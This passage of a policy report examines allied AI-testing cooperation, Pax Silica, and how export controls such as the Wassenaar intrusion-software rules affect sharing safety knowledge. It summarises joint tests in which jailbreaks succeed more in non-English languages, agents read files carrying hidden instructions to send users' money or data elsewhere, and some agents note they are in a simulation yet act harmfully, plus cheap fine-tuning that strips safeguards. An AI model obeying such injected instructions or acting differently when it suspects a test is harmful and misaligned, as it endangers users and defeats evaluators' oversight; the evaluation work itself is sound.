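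The Chinese framework is probably the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. An action plan released at the same time called for information-sharing between governments about threats and systems to test AI for risks. China's proposals contain more about AI safety than Pax Silica's first two texts do. But like those texts, they are statements of intent, and they don't oblige any Chinese laboratory to admit foreign testers.

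China's offer of help is likely to appeal to many of the governments that Washington is courting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes six months of consultations before a United Nations dialogue on AI, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with developing their own skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country that wants American chips and Chinese training has little reason to give up either, and the choice would be especially awkward for Kazakhstan, which shares a long border with China.

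American officials have a reasonable argument for demanding that governments choose between the two groups. A government that belongs to both might pass on technology or data that its partners had shared in confidence, and those partners would then share less. But the letter's reported aim was to limit China's access to resources for developing advanced AI, and Washington could pursue that by asking members to protect shared technology, whatever other organisations they joined.

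A ban on joining both groups would do more harm to safety cooperation. It could make officials wary of any forum that China leads, including one where laboratories exchange warnings about accidents. It would also seem inconsistent with Washington's conduct, since Trump and Xi had agreed that year to improve communication on AI risks. An exception for talks about accidents and misuse would avoid much of this harm, because such talks can take place without transferring the technology the United States wants to protect.

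### The case for the group and the case against it

Supporters see Pax Silica primarily as insurance against an accident, a war or a hostile government interrupting chip supply chains at any point. The European Commission joined to strengthen these supply chains, coordinate with trusted partners and create opportunities for European business. Protection against theft would also help safety, as the Diffusion Framework's security conditions would have.

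Regular contact between members may prove as valuable as any written agreement. The UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes the work as meetings and follow-up by the same few people, who make progress in small steps. CoCom's officials learned to rely on one another in much the same way. The Emirati delegation to the June summit also included technology companies such as G42, whose engineers would have to carry out any security or safety measures that governments agreed on.

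Chinese official media reject this picture. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper had published a similar attack, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a day earlier. The three texts restrict no trade, so "blockade" is too strong a word for them, though it comes closer to describing the chip controls that some members apply under their own laws. Pax Silica as a whole had already grown too large to be called "small". "Exclusive" is fairer, because the founding text promises access to trusted partners without explaining how a country earns that trust.

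Critics in friendly countries worry more about dependence. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the group as a "political and material perimeter" and argues that Europe's lack of a joint semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, even though it has ASML. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub covering about 3,000 football fields. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* says the initiative could change the region's security arrangements as well as trade.

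Bean lists complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still regards it as the best-placed grouping of its kind. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

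Critics describe Pax Silica as both an empty gesture and a source of dependence, and each criticism fits a different part of it. The shared institutions are weak, with no treaty and little confirmed money. The dependence comes from American control of chips and models, which predates the group and which the group does nothing to limit. Stronger institutions could therefore help the smaller members if they required members to consult each other before cutting off supplies.

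### How the group does on the four tests

Pax Silica's rules bind members' own conduct only loosely. Unlike CoCom, the coalition asks members to protect technology and infrastructure at home, a pledge that could cover American laboratories' model weights as well as Japanese chip factories. This is a modest step towards a safety norm, and it could restore some of the protection for weights that the United States dropped when it repealed the Diffusion Framework. But members decide for themselves what the pledge requires, and it covers only security. A developer could secure its weights and still release an untested model to the public without violating any of the three texts.

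Pax Silica's declared tasks do not include sharing safety knowledge. Its officials may share information about smugglers, thieves and weak points in supply chains. Most of the founders already exchange methods for testing models through the separate AI testing network, so they have the necessary experts but have not brought them into Pax Silica.

Nobody checks compliance with the texts. The nearest thing to verification is the proposed Silicon Highway, a cargo system that would start in Panama. It would use cryptography to verify shipments, compare manifests with customs records and use AI to flag risky cargo. Approved shippers would pass through faster. The State Department offered awards of up to $50 million each, but the public listing gave total programme funding as $0, and Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed an award by 17 November. If it worked, the system could help officials trace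 chips to a data centre, which would help anyone who later wanted to attach safety conditions to the chips, but it would provide no information about the models trained on them.

Pax Silica gives a rival no clear way to join. None of the three texts names China, and a government might be able to meet the Declaration's standard of "fair market practices", but the Declaration sets no measurable criteria or procedure for admission. The San Francisco signatories also describe themselves as "aligned partners". Because alignment here is political, China could not meet that description by improving its laboratories' safety. Nor does Pax Silica let outsiders commit to its rules without joining, as they can with the nuclear suppliers' guidelines.

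## Shared testing of AI models by allied governments

Six of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration also test AI models together through a separate body, which they founded with four other governments in November 2024. That body does not restrict trade, so its work is good evidence of how far allied governments can take safety cooperation that does not involve export controls.

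### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the founding conference of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, and the United States became its first chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They take part through technical offices that work on AI evaluation. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three initial tasks for the network: managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and assessing the risks of advanced AI.

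Britain's AI Safety Institute soon became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the whole group also dropped "safety" from its name, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

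The network now has a narrower mandate, which it describes as building recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. A measurement body can report that a model writes working attack software without saying whether anyone should release the model. The network's name no longer commits members to a view on what counts as safe, though they still want to know whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages.

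That may have made it easier for the United States to stay. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The last aim is part of the contest with China and is an odd fit for a scientific network, although it is one member's aim and not the group's.

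### One model, three sets of scores

The first joint exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights. Their aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, not to produce new results, so they accepted that their public tests were probably too easy to show differences between leading models.

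The three institutes' scores did not match at first. The table shows percentage accuracy for the maths problems and F1 scores for reading comprehension. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first scores | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
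| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap in maths scores to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model produce. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the teams had fixed these problems.

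Debugging could not remove the gap in reading comprehension scores, which had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. All three scores were correct for the method used, but a government that received only the 73.3 or only the 82.7 would have misjudged what the model could do.

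The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main strand in full. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each institute had people who knew the language grade the answers. A third AI model also graded them, so the institutes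 could compare its grades with the human ones.

Reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The Korean team examined 127 jailbreaking prompts to which the models had responded differently in Korean and English. Of these, 29 worked only in English and 98 only in Korean, so an institute that tested only in English would have missed most of the failures.

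Australia and Japan repeated some of the tests on their own systems. Japan's institute found that attacks of this kind succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3 percent in English. In Singapore's run, reviewers judged about half of at least one model's Japanese answers in the same category acceptable. The runs used different grading, so the gap between the two Japanese-language results may mean little, but both suggest that some models are vulnerable to these attacks in Japanese.

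Grading also caused problems. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu ones, often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. When the model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, the French reviewer thought the instructions were detailed enough to use and the English reviewer did not. Canadian reviewers noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for piracy in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

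A smaller part of the testing, led by Britain, measured hacking skills. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 runs on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and 130,000 on a test that France had developed internally. France let others use this unpublished test, a small example of the trust that joint testing requires.

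### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data elsewhere.

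One agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results for some categories had reached about 99 percent. The drop can't be attributed to unsafe behaviour alone, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of innocent tasks ended in such failures of execution. In a few cases the agent remarked that it was in a simulation and did the harmful thing anyway, so it is unclear how it would have acted if it had believed the task was real.

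The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23 and 28 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. They were usually more lenient than the reviewers.

Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that its AI Office was one of three members to run these tests. The other two were Britain and Australia. The testers gave two open models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier Intercode puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. The models solved around a tenth or less of the Cybench puzzles and between half and two-thirds of the easier set. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), brought almost no extra successes.

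Some failures were caused by faults in the test rather than by the models, which the final scores alone would not show. The transcripts contained signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and that mistake caused four failures in ten attempts.

Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt the performance of the model they call E and left F largely unaffected. The official summary swaps the two models. The mistake had no important consequences, but a similar one in a warning about a dangerous model could lead a government to act against the wrong product.

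### Whether the United States took part

The United States does not appear in the published lists of participants for either 2025 exercise. Two pages from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), name the same nine participants as the full reports.

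The lists for the language exercise are incomplete. The network's Paris paper credits the United States, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission with input and analysis on the hacking tests. The full report that omits the United States covers only the multilingual tests. So the United States did take part, but in a supporting role, whereas it had helped lead the pilot.

The only sign of American participation in the agent exercise is a footnote in Seah and colleagues' report, which credits CAISI with the version of Cybench that the testers used. Anyone could have downloaded that version. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part in the two exercises, but ten is probably the size of the network, since the exercise reports name nine participants.

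None of these documents explains why the United States was absent. The American institute had just changed its name and mandate, and MLex's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* described the speculation that the British and American changes had caused before the July meeting in Canada. The United States had not left the network, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December. But the largest joint exercise to date went ahead without the government whose companies build most of the leading models. That is encouraging for the scientific work of the other nine, but less so for their chances of examining the next American model before its release.

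### What the members have agreed since

After San Diego the members turned to written guidance. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- fit the settings to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday use
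- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

Most of this is standard scientific practice, and several points address problems that arose in the joint exercises. For example, if the three pilot teams had published their settings with their scores, an outsider could have seen why the reading results differed.

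The five open questions are more political. Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how rigid a common report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. They also had not agreed on what to share and what to withhold, the question that matters most to a coalition that also controls technology.

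The network, now known as NAAIMES, issued its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* says that graders should always apply the same standards to models' answers, but that the instructions given to each model may differ, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of what that model can do. It also tells evaluators to check automated grading against human judgement on a sample of answers.

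The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave when left to itself, and the interpretation of results. These subjects bear most directly on misuse and loss of control, so the members have agreed first where the stakes are lowest. They have, however, named agents as the next topic. Neither the February nor the July account of their work mentions a fourth joint exercise.

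### Two memberships compared

| Governments | In the testing network | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, European Union, France, Kenya | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes |

The overlap shows that six governments see no conflict between restricting AI technology and testing it jointly, but not that either effort influences the other. A government can send engineers to one and diplomats to the other without the two groups sharing their work. The dates also make a common design less likely, since the network is two years older than the declaration and a year older than Pax Silica.

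If the six moved their testing into the coalition, they would lose partners that have contributed to the joint testing exercises. France supplied a hacking test and tried an alternative grading method. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the agent hacking tests. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and Canada analysed transcripts and handled Cantonese and Farsi. The four governments that would replace them have no record in the joint exercises.

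Testing and restriction are most closely connected in the United States, where the Commerce Department houses both CAISI and BIS, the bureau that licenses chip exports. An allied institute that sends CAISI a worrying result is sending it to the department that suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### What one government needs in order to rely on another's test

The first obstacle to shared testing is access to the models. The joint exercises relied mainly on models whose weights anyone could download, which made them easy to organise but left out the most capable systems. To examine a model before its release, an institute needs the developer's consent or a law that compels access. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reports a precedent for doing this jointly, in which the American and British institutes tested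 an Anthropic model. But it also describes Britain as leaning away from making such access compulsory. The American tests of hacking ability described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) are voluntary too. An ally's access to an American model therefore depends on the company's consent and, since June 2026, on the US government's permission as well.

The testers must also test the same model in the same way, because the pilot showed that the exact model version, the output limit and the prompt wording can each change a score. The pilot report suggested that institutes register their experimental plans in advance and agree on how to report negative results. Without these steps, a second government can't tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the first government didn't test it very hard.

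Confidentiality makes both of these harder. An institute may hold a company's trade secrets, questions about biological weapons that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and test items that lose their value if developers train on them. The network's reports leave out details even when the material is harmless. The language report names its two models but doesn't show which one got which score, and the agent report doesn't name its models at all. Withholding these details keeps companies cooperative and suited exercises meant to improve methods, but a health ministry couldn't use such reports to decide whether to install one of the products. Institutes that wanted to act on one another's findings would need a private channel for names, transcripts and dangerous details, alongside a public summary.

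Even with all this in place, a government has to believe that the tester was free to report bad news. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) describes a testing centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. Its results may be sound, but allies would have to trust them without proof.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders set out what private evaluators need to be independent when they work inside AI companies. They ask that evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, take no payment that depends on their findings, and publish their methods and the terms of their access. They also ask companies to admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Government institutes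 have conflicts of interest too, because their ministers may want a national company to succeed or a foreign one to fail. Using several evaluators would work quite well for governments as well. At least two institutes from different countries should test the same model, and each should be free to publish its dissent.

### Whether to tie testing to export controls

The best argument for connecting the network to a coalition with enforcement power is that the network has none. As long as testing is voluntary for companies, institutes may have the least access to the developers they most need to test. Export officials, who decide who gets advanced chips, could require buyers to let a network institute test the models they train on them. An ally such as Japan could also ask for a share in testing American models in return for its restrictions on chipmaking machines.

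Export-control officials also have habits of secrecy that scientists lack. They already share licence refusals, intelligence about buyers and commercially sensitive details with their foreign counterparts. A warning that a model can help design a pathogen would need similar confidentiality. This argument is weaker than the one about leverage, because institutes could set up a secure channel without any link to trade, and the joint test of Anthropic's model did not need an export-control regime.

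However, the same test result can inform both safety work and export controls. Suppose an institute finds that a foreign laboratory's new model has nearly caught up with the leading models at hacking. A safety engineer would learn that the model needs better safeguards, while an export official would learn that the laboratory has found enough computing power somewhere, and perhaps that its suppliers belong on a restricted list. If developers expect export officials to see their results, they will show testers as little as possible. Chinese laboratories would have the most to fear, and the stated American aim of countering authoritarian influence does little to reassure them.

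Allies would face this problem too. Every foreign user of Fable 5 lost access because officials were worried about a jailbreak. A British or Japanese tester who found the next jailbreak would have to consider that reporting it could lead to their own country losing access to the model.

High stakes would also put pressure on governments' choice of test methods. A licence might require a model to score below 80 on a test of dangerous skill. If that test were as sensitive to prompting as the pilot's reading test, the model could fail with a score of 82.7 under the American instructions but pass with 73.3 under the British ones. Each government could then get the result it preferred by choosing between reasonable methods, without falsifying anything.

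Whether to link testing to export controls depends largely on whether access or candour is scarcer. Leverage can get testers access to a model, but it can't make engineers volunteer what they know about its weak points, and a tester with a few weeks and an unfamiliar system depends on that help. Access probably matters more for routine tests of known dangers, and candour for new kinds of failure. This favours a limited link, in which export officials may require a test but the results go to the testing institutes. Nuclear suppliers have a similar arrangement with the IAEA, whose inspectors don't work for the seller. But the institutes could hardly keep an alarming result from their own governments, so members would need to agree beforehand on what they may do with one.

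### The network against the four tests

The network's greatest strength is the exchange of safety knowledge, which is the weakest area of both CoCom and Pax Silica. Its members have shared code, transcripts, translations and an unpublished test, and they have found errors in one another's work that they might have missed alone.

The network does much less to bind its members' own conduct. Its institutes examine technology from member countries, including American and French models, which an arrangement for denying technology to others would not need to do. But no member has to test a model before release or act on the results. The guidance mentions that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations that others can reproduce, and the network does not make that requirement any more binding.

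Members have so few duties that there is little compliance to check, but they can check each other's results. In the pilot, three teams ran the same test, noticed that their numbers disagreed, and opened their logs and found out why. An agreement with real obligations would need this skill, along with inspectors who had a right to enter.

China is not a member of the network, whose ten founders of 2024 were still its only members in July 2026. China and Washington discuss AI risk through other channels. Yet a Chinese institute could already follow the network's guidance, which is public and addresses evaluators both inside and outside the network. It could also use the testing software and multilingual prompts, which are public too. Admitting China as a full member would not require lifting an embargo, but it would be harder than sharing public materials, because the other members would have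 to decide which transcripts and dangerous details to share with it.

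## How export controls can block the exchange of safety knowledge

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, since a buyer who learns how to make a machine no longer needs to import one. But people who defend a system often need the same knowledge as people who attack it. A rule against exporting instructions for breaking into a computer can also cover a report that shows the manufacturer how someone could break in. Similarly, before a testing institute sends a foreign colleague a transcript of a model writing attack software, its lawyers may have to ask whether sending it counts as an export.

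Export controls can also deter exchanges that they permit. An engineer who passes on a warning rarely gains much personally, while a licensing mistake can bring a fine or prosecution. When the rules are unclear, the cautious choice is to say nothing. Security researchers faced this problem after the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to its control list in December 2013.

### The wording of 2013

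The new controls targeted companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The digital-rights group Access Now gives the examples of FinFisher and HackingTeam, whose products provide remote access to other people's computers and phones. In joint comments to the US government, EFF (2015), another digital-rights group, cited wide evidence that such exports had made human-rights abuses easier, but also warned that the controls would harm security research and testing tools.

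Members defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They listed systems and programs built specifically for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

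Both parts of the entry covered defensive work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software. Firms that test their clients' security use programs that communicate with exploits, and a written explanation of how to build an exploit is technology for developing intrusion software. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the text did not clearly separate tools like FinFisher from information about vulnerabilities or programs that install updates automatically.

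In May 2015 BIS proposed to adopt the text in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". BIS would also have refused licences by default for products that supported attacks on flaws still unknown to the manufacturer.

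If a researcher in Texas had found a flaw in a German company's router, the proposal would have required her to get a licence before sending the company her unpublished account of how to exploit it. US export rules don't cover published information, so she could have posted the same account online without a licence, exposing the flaw to attackers before the company could fix it.

BIS received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said that the entries were too broad, that legitimate work would need too many licences and that the control on technology could cripple research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that the security companies Symantec and FireEye thought the definition covered ordinary protective software, some of which also modifies a system's code.

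### A cancelled contest

The fear of breaking the rules had already affected Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers demonstrate new exploits. Its sponsor, a research programme at Hewlett-Packard (HP), bought the flaws and immediately gave the details to the makers of the affected products. In 2015 HP withdrew from the contest in Japan. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP as blaming "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in participating countries. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules, though its representative would not confirm the figure to Threatpost, a security news site.

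HP's organisers had told entrants to an earlier contest that "exploits are export controlled items", according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. But BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains that the Wassenaar decisions did not control exploits themselves. The organisers still had reason to worry, because a winner would also have to explain how the exploit worked, and the 2013 text covered that explanation. Lawyers could hardly separate the exploit from the explanation while a contest was running.

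We can't infer from one cancelled contest how many flaws went unreported across the industry. The deterrence also wasn't all harmful. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold exploits to intelligence agencies, responded to the 2013 change by promising to supply only approved agencies in approved countries. Since the list did not include exploits themselves, the uncertainty that led HP to withdraw may also have made VUPEN more careful.

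### The wording of 2017

BIS could have softened its own proposal, but other members would still have been applying the agreed text. The United States therefore returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate that text. Changing it required the consent of every member, including Russia. One participant in the talks wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences.

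The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records the new exemptions, and its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) gives the full text.

| Subject | Wording of 2013 | Wording after the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
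| Technology for developing intrusion software | No exemption for defenders | Does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |
| Software that only delivers updates | No exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update and the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a listed tool for it |

The first change narrowed the entry to tools that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, such as the console from which an operator runs spyware on someone's phone. The entry no longer covers programs that only communicate with an exploit, but it still covers many commercial security-testing products because they direct exploits to imitate a real attack.

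The second change helped researchers the most. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. The researcher in Texas can now write privately to the router company about a flaw without a licence, even if neither ever publishes it. Governments kept the right to check that a supposed disclosure was genuine.

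The exemption for disclosure covers information and not tools, so CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, overstated the change when it reported that researchers would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to sell or share their tools abroad. BIS filled much of this gap in 2021 with a licence exception that lets exporters send the listed tools to most destinations. Exporters can't use the exception if they know someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

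The exception also limits sharing with foreign governments. In an example from BIS, an American expert trains the security staff of a company in one of the countries BIS treats most cautiously, which include China and Russia. The expert can share listed software with the staff under the exception, but needs a licence if a few of that country's officials join the class.

Members took four years to amend the text, and the United States took almost four more to issue its own rule. The case is good evidence that a control regime can correct this kind of mistake, but AI testers could not wait almost eight years for permission to exchange warnings.

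### When telling a colleague counts as exporting

If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A conversation or a shared screen can count as a release. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but many engineers on temporary visas do.

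An AI laboratory in California with Chinese, Indian and French employees might therefore need to check the US licensing rules for three countries before one technical meeting. In its 2015 proposal, BIS asked companies how many deemed-export licences they would need. The 2021 exception removed much of this burden for hacking tools, because a private company can usually share them with its foreign staff, except those who act for a restricted government or come from an embargoed country. The June 2026 order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much stricter because it covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees.

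Export controls don't apply to published information, whoever receives it. They also don't apply to fundamental research, meaning research whose results the scientists intend to publish and are free to share. Two university colleagues of different nationalities can therefore discuss an experiment before the paper appears. They lose this protection if they accept secrecy terms from a sponsor, and AI companies commonly want such terms before they let outsiders test an unreleased model. The agreement that gives testers access can therefore make it harder for them to discuss the results.

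### A published method, a test result and a shared model

Published test methods are the simplest case because export controls exempt them. The allied testing network has put its guidance online, so an American evaluator may discuss it with a colleague at a Chinese institute. The exemption does not automatically cover unpublished code or private advice on getting better results from the method.

Whether export controls cover an unpublished test result depends on how detailed it is. An institute could probably report how many hacking puzzles a model solved, because no one could learn to build an attack from the score alone. BIS also lets people describe attackers' tactics or name products that may contain a flaw. But a full transcript of the model devising a new attack might include technology for developing intrusion software.

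The institute could send that transcript to the company whose software the model had attacked, since the company can repair the software. Another testing institute usually cannot, so sending it the transcript probably would not count as vulnerability disclosure. The licence exception would still cover a British government institute. A Chinese institute would need a licence, and an Israeli one generally would too, although Israel is a founder of Pax Silica.

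The 2017 exemption would therefore be an incomplete template for AI. A router's manufacturer is clearly responsible for fixing a flaw in it. If testers discover that an AI model can help someone design a pathogen, its developer can add safeguards, but other governments also need to know because laboratories in their countries may soon train models with the same ability. An exemption for AI safety would have to cover these governments and their testing institutes as well as the developer.

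Anyone may share a model's published weights, and the United States has dropped its specific control on unpublished ones. Testers can also use a model remotely. BIS said in 2022 that running security-testing software from an American server was not an export, and the same reasoning could apply to a foreign tester who sends questions to a model in an American data centre. But the June 2026 order restricted foreigners' use of two models, so testers can't rely on that reasoning.

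Governments have reason to be cautious about sharing model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2024 experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. However, the model was closed and the researchers trained it through its developer's own service, so withholding the weights would not have prevented this. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unmonitored channels. For testers, that alternative could be supervised access to the model on the developer's servers.

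### Which safety work rivals could share

Export law sorts knowledge mainly by subject, recipient and purpose. It doesn't ask whether a particular kind of safety research would help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, took up that question in April 2025. They identified four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
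- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a participant the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assessed four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computing power and research software.

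| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

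Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two. The ratings are their own judgements, and they did not set out to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. The missing comparison matters most for protocols. These are safe to share largely because they contain what everyone already knows, so rivals could agree on many of them and learn little.

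Verification is a better test of the ranking because it could be valuable as well as safe. Suppose American and Chinese engineers develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used. Knowing the total would not make either side's models more capable. The greater dangers are that inspectors could learn how a data centre is secured, or that one side could hide a backdoor in the method and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. Open development would also ease the licensing problem, since export rules don't cover published code.

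The favourable rating is less convincing for checks built into the chips. Engineers might need to discuss the design of processors that the United States refuses to sell to China, and US rules also restrict sharing that knowledge. Work that carries a modest security risk could still be illegal without a licence. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for devices that work independently of the chip's design, which rivals could more easily develop together.

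Evaluations rank lower partly because testers try to get a model's best performance, as the American team did in the allied network's 2024 pilot. A rival that learned a better technique for this could use it to improve its own models. Tests for biological or hacking skills also contain specialist knowledge that could help an attacker.

But "evaluations" is a broad category. A test of whether a model gives biased answers reveals no weapons secrets, and rivals could contribute knowledge of their own languages to such a test. Early experiments also suggest that testers can examine a model in a secure environment without revealing the test questions. It would make more sense to sort evaluations by subject than to restrict them all. However, the most sensitive tests, on weapons and hacking, are also the ones whose results other countries most need to know.

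### When safety knowledge also raises capability

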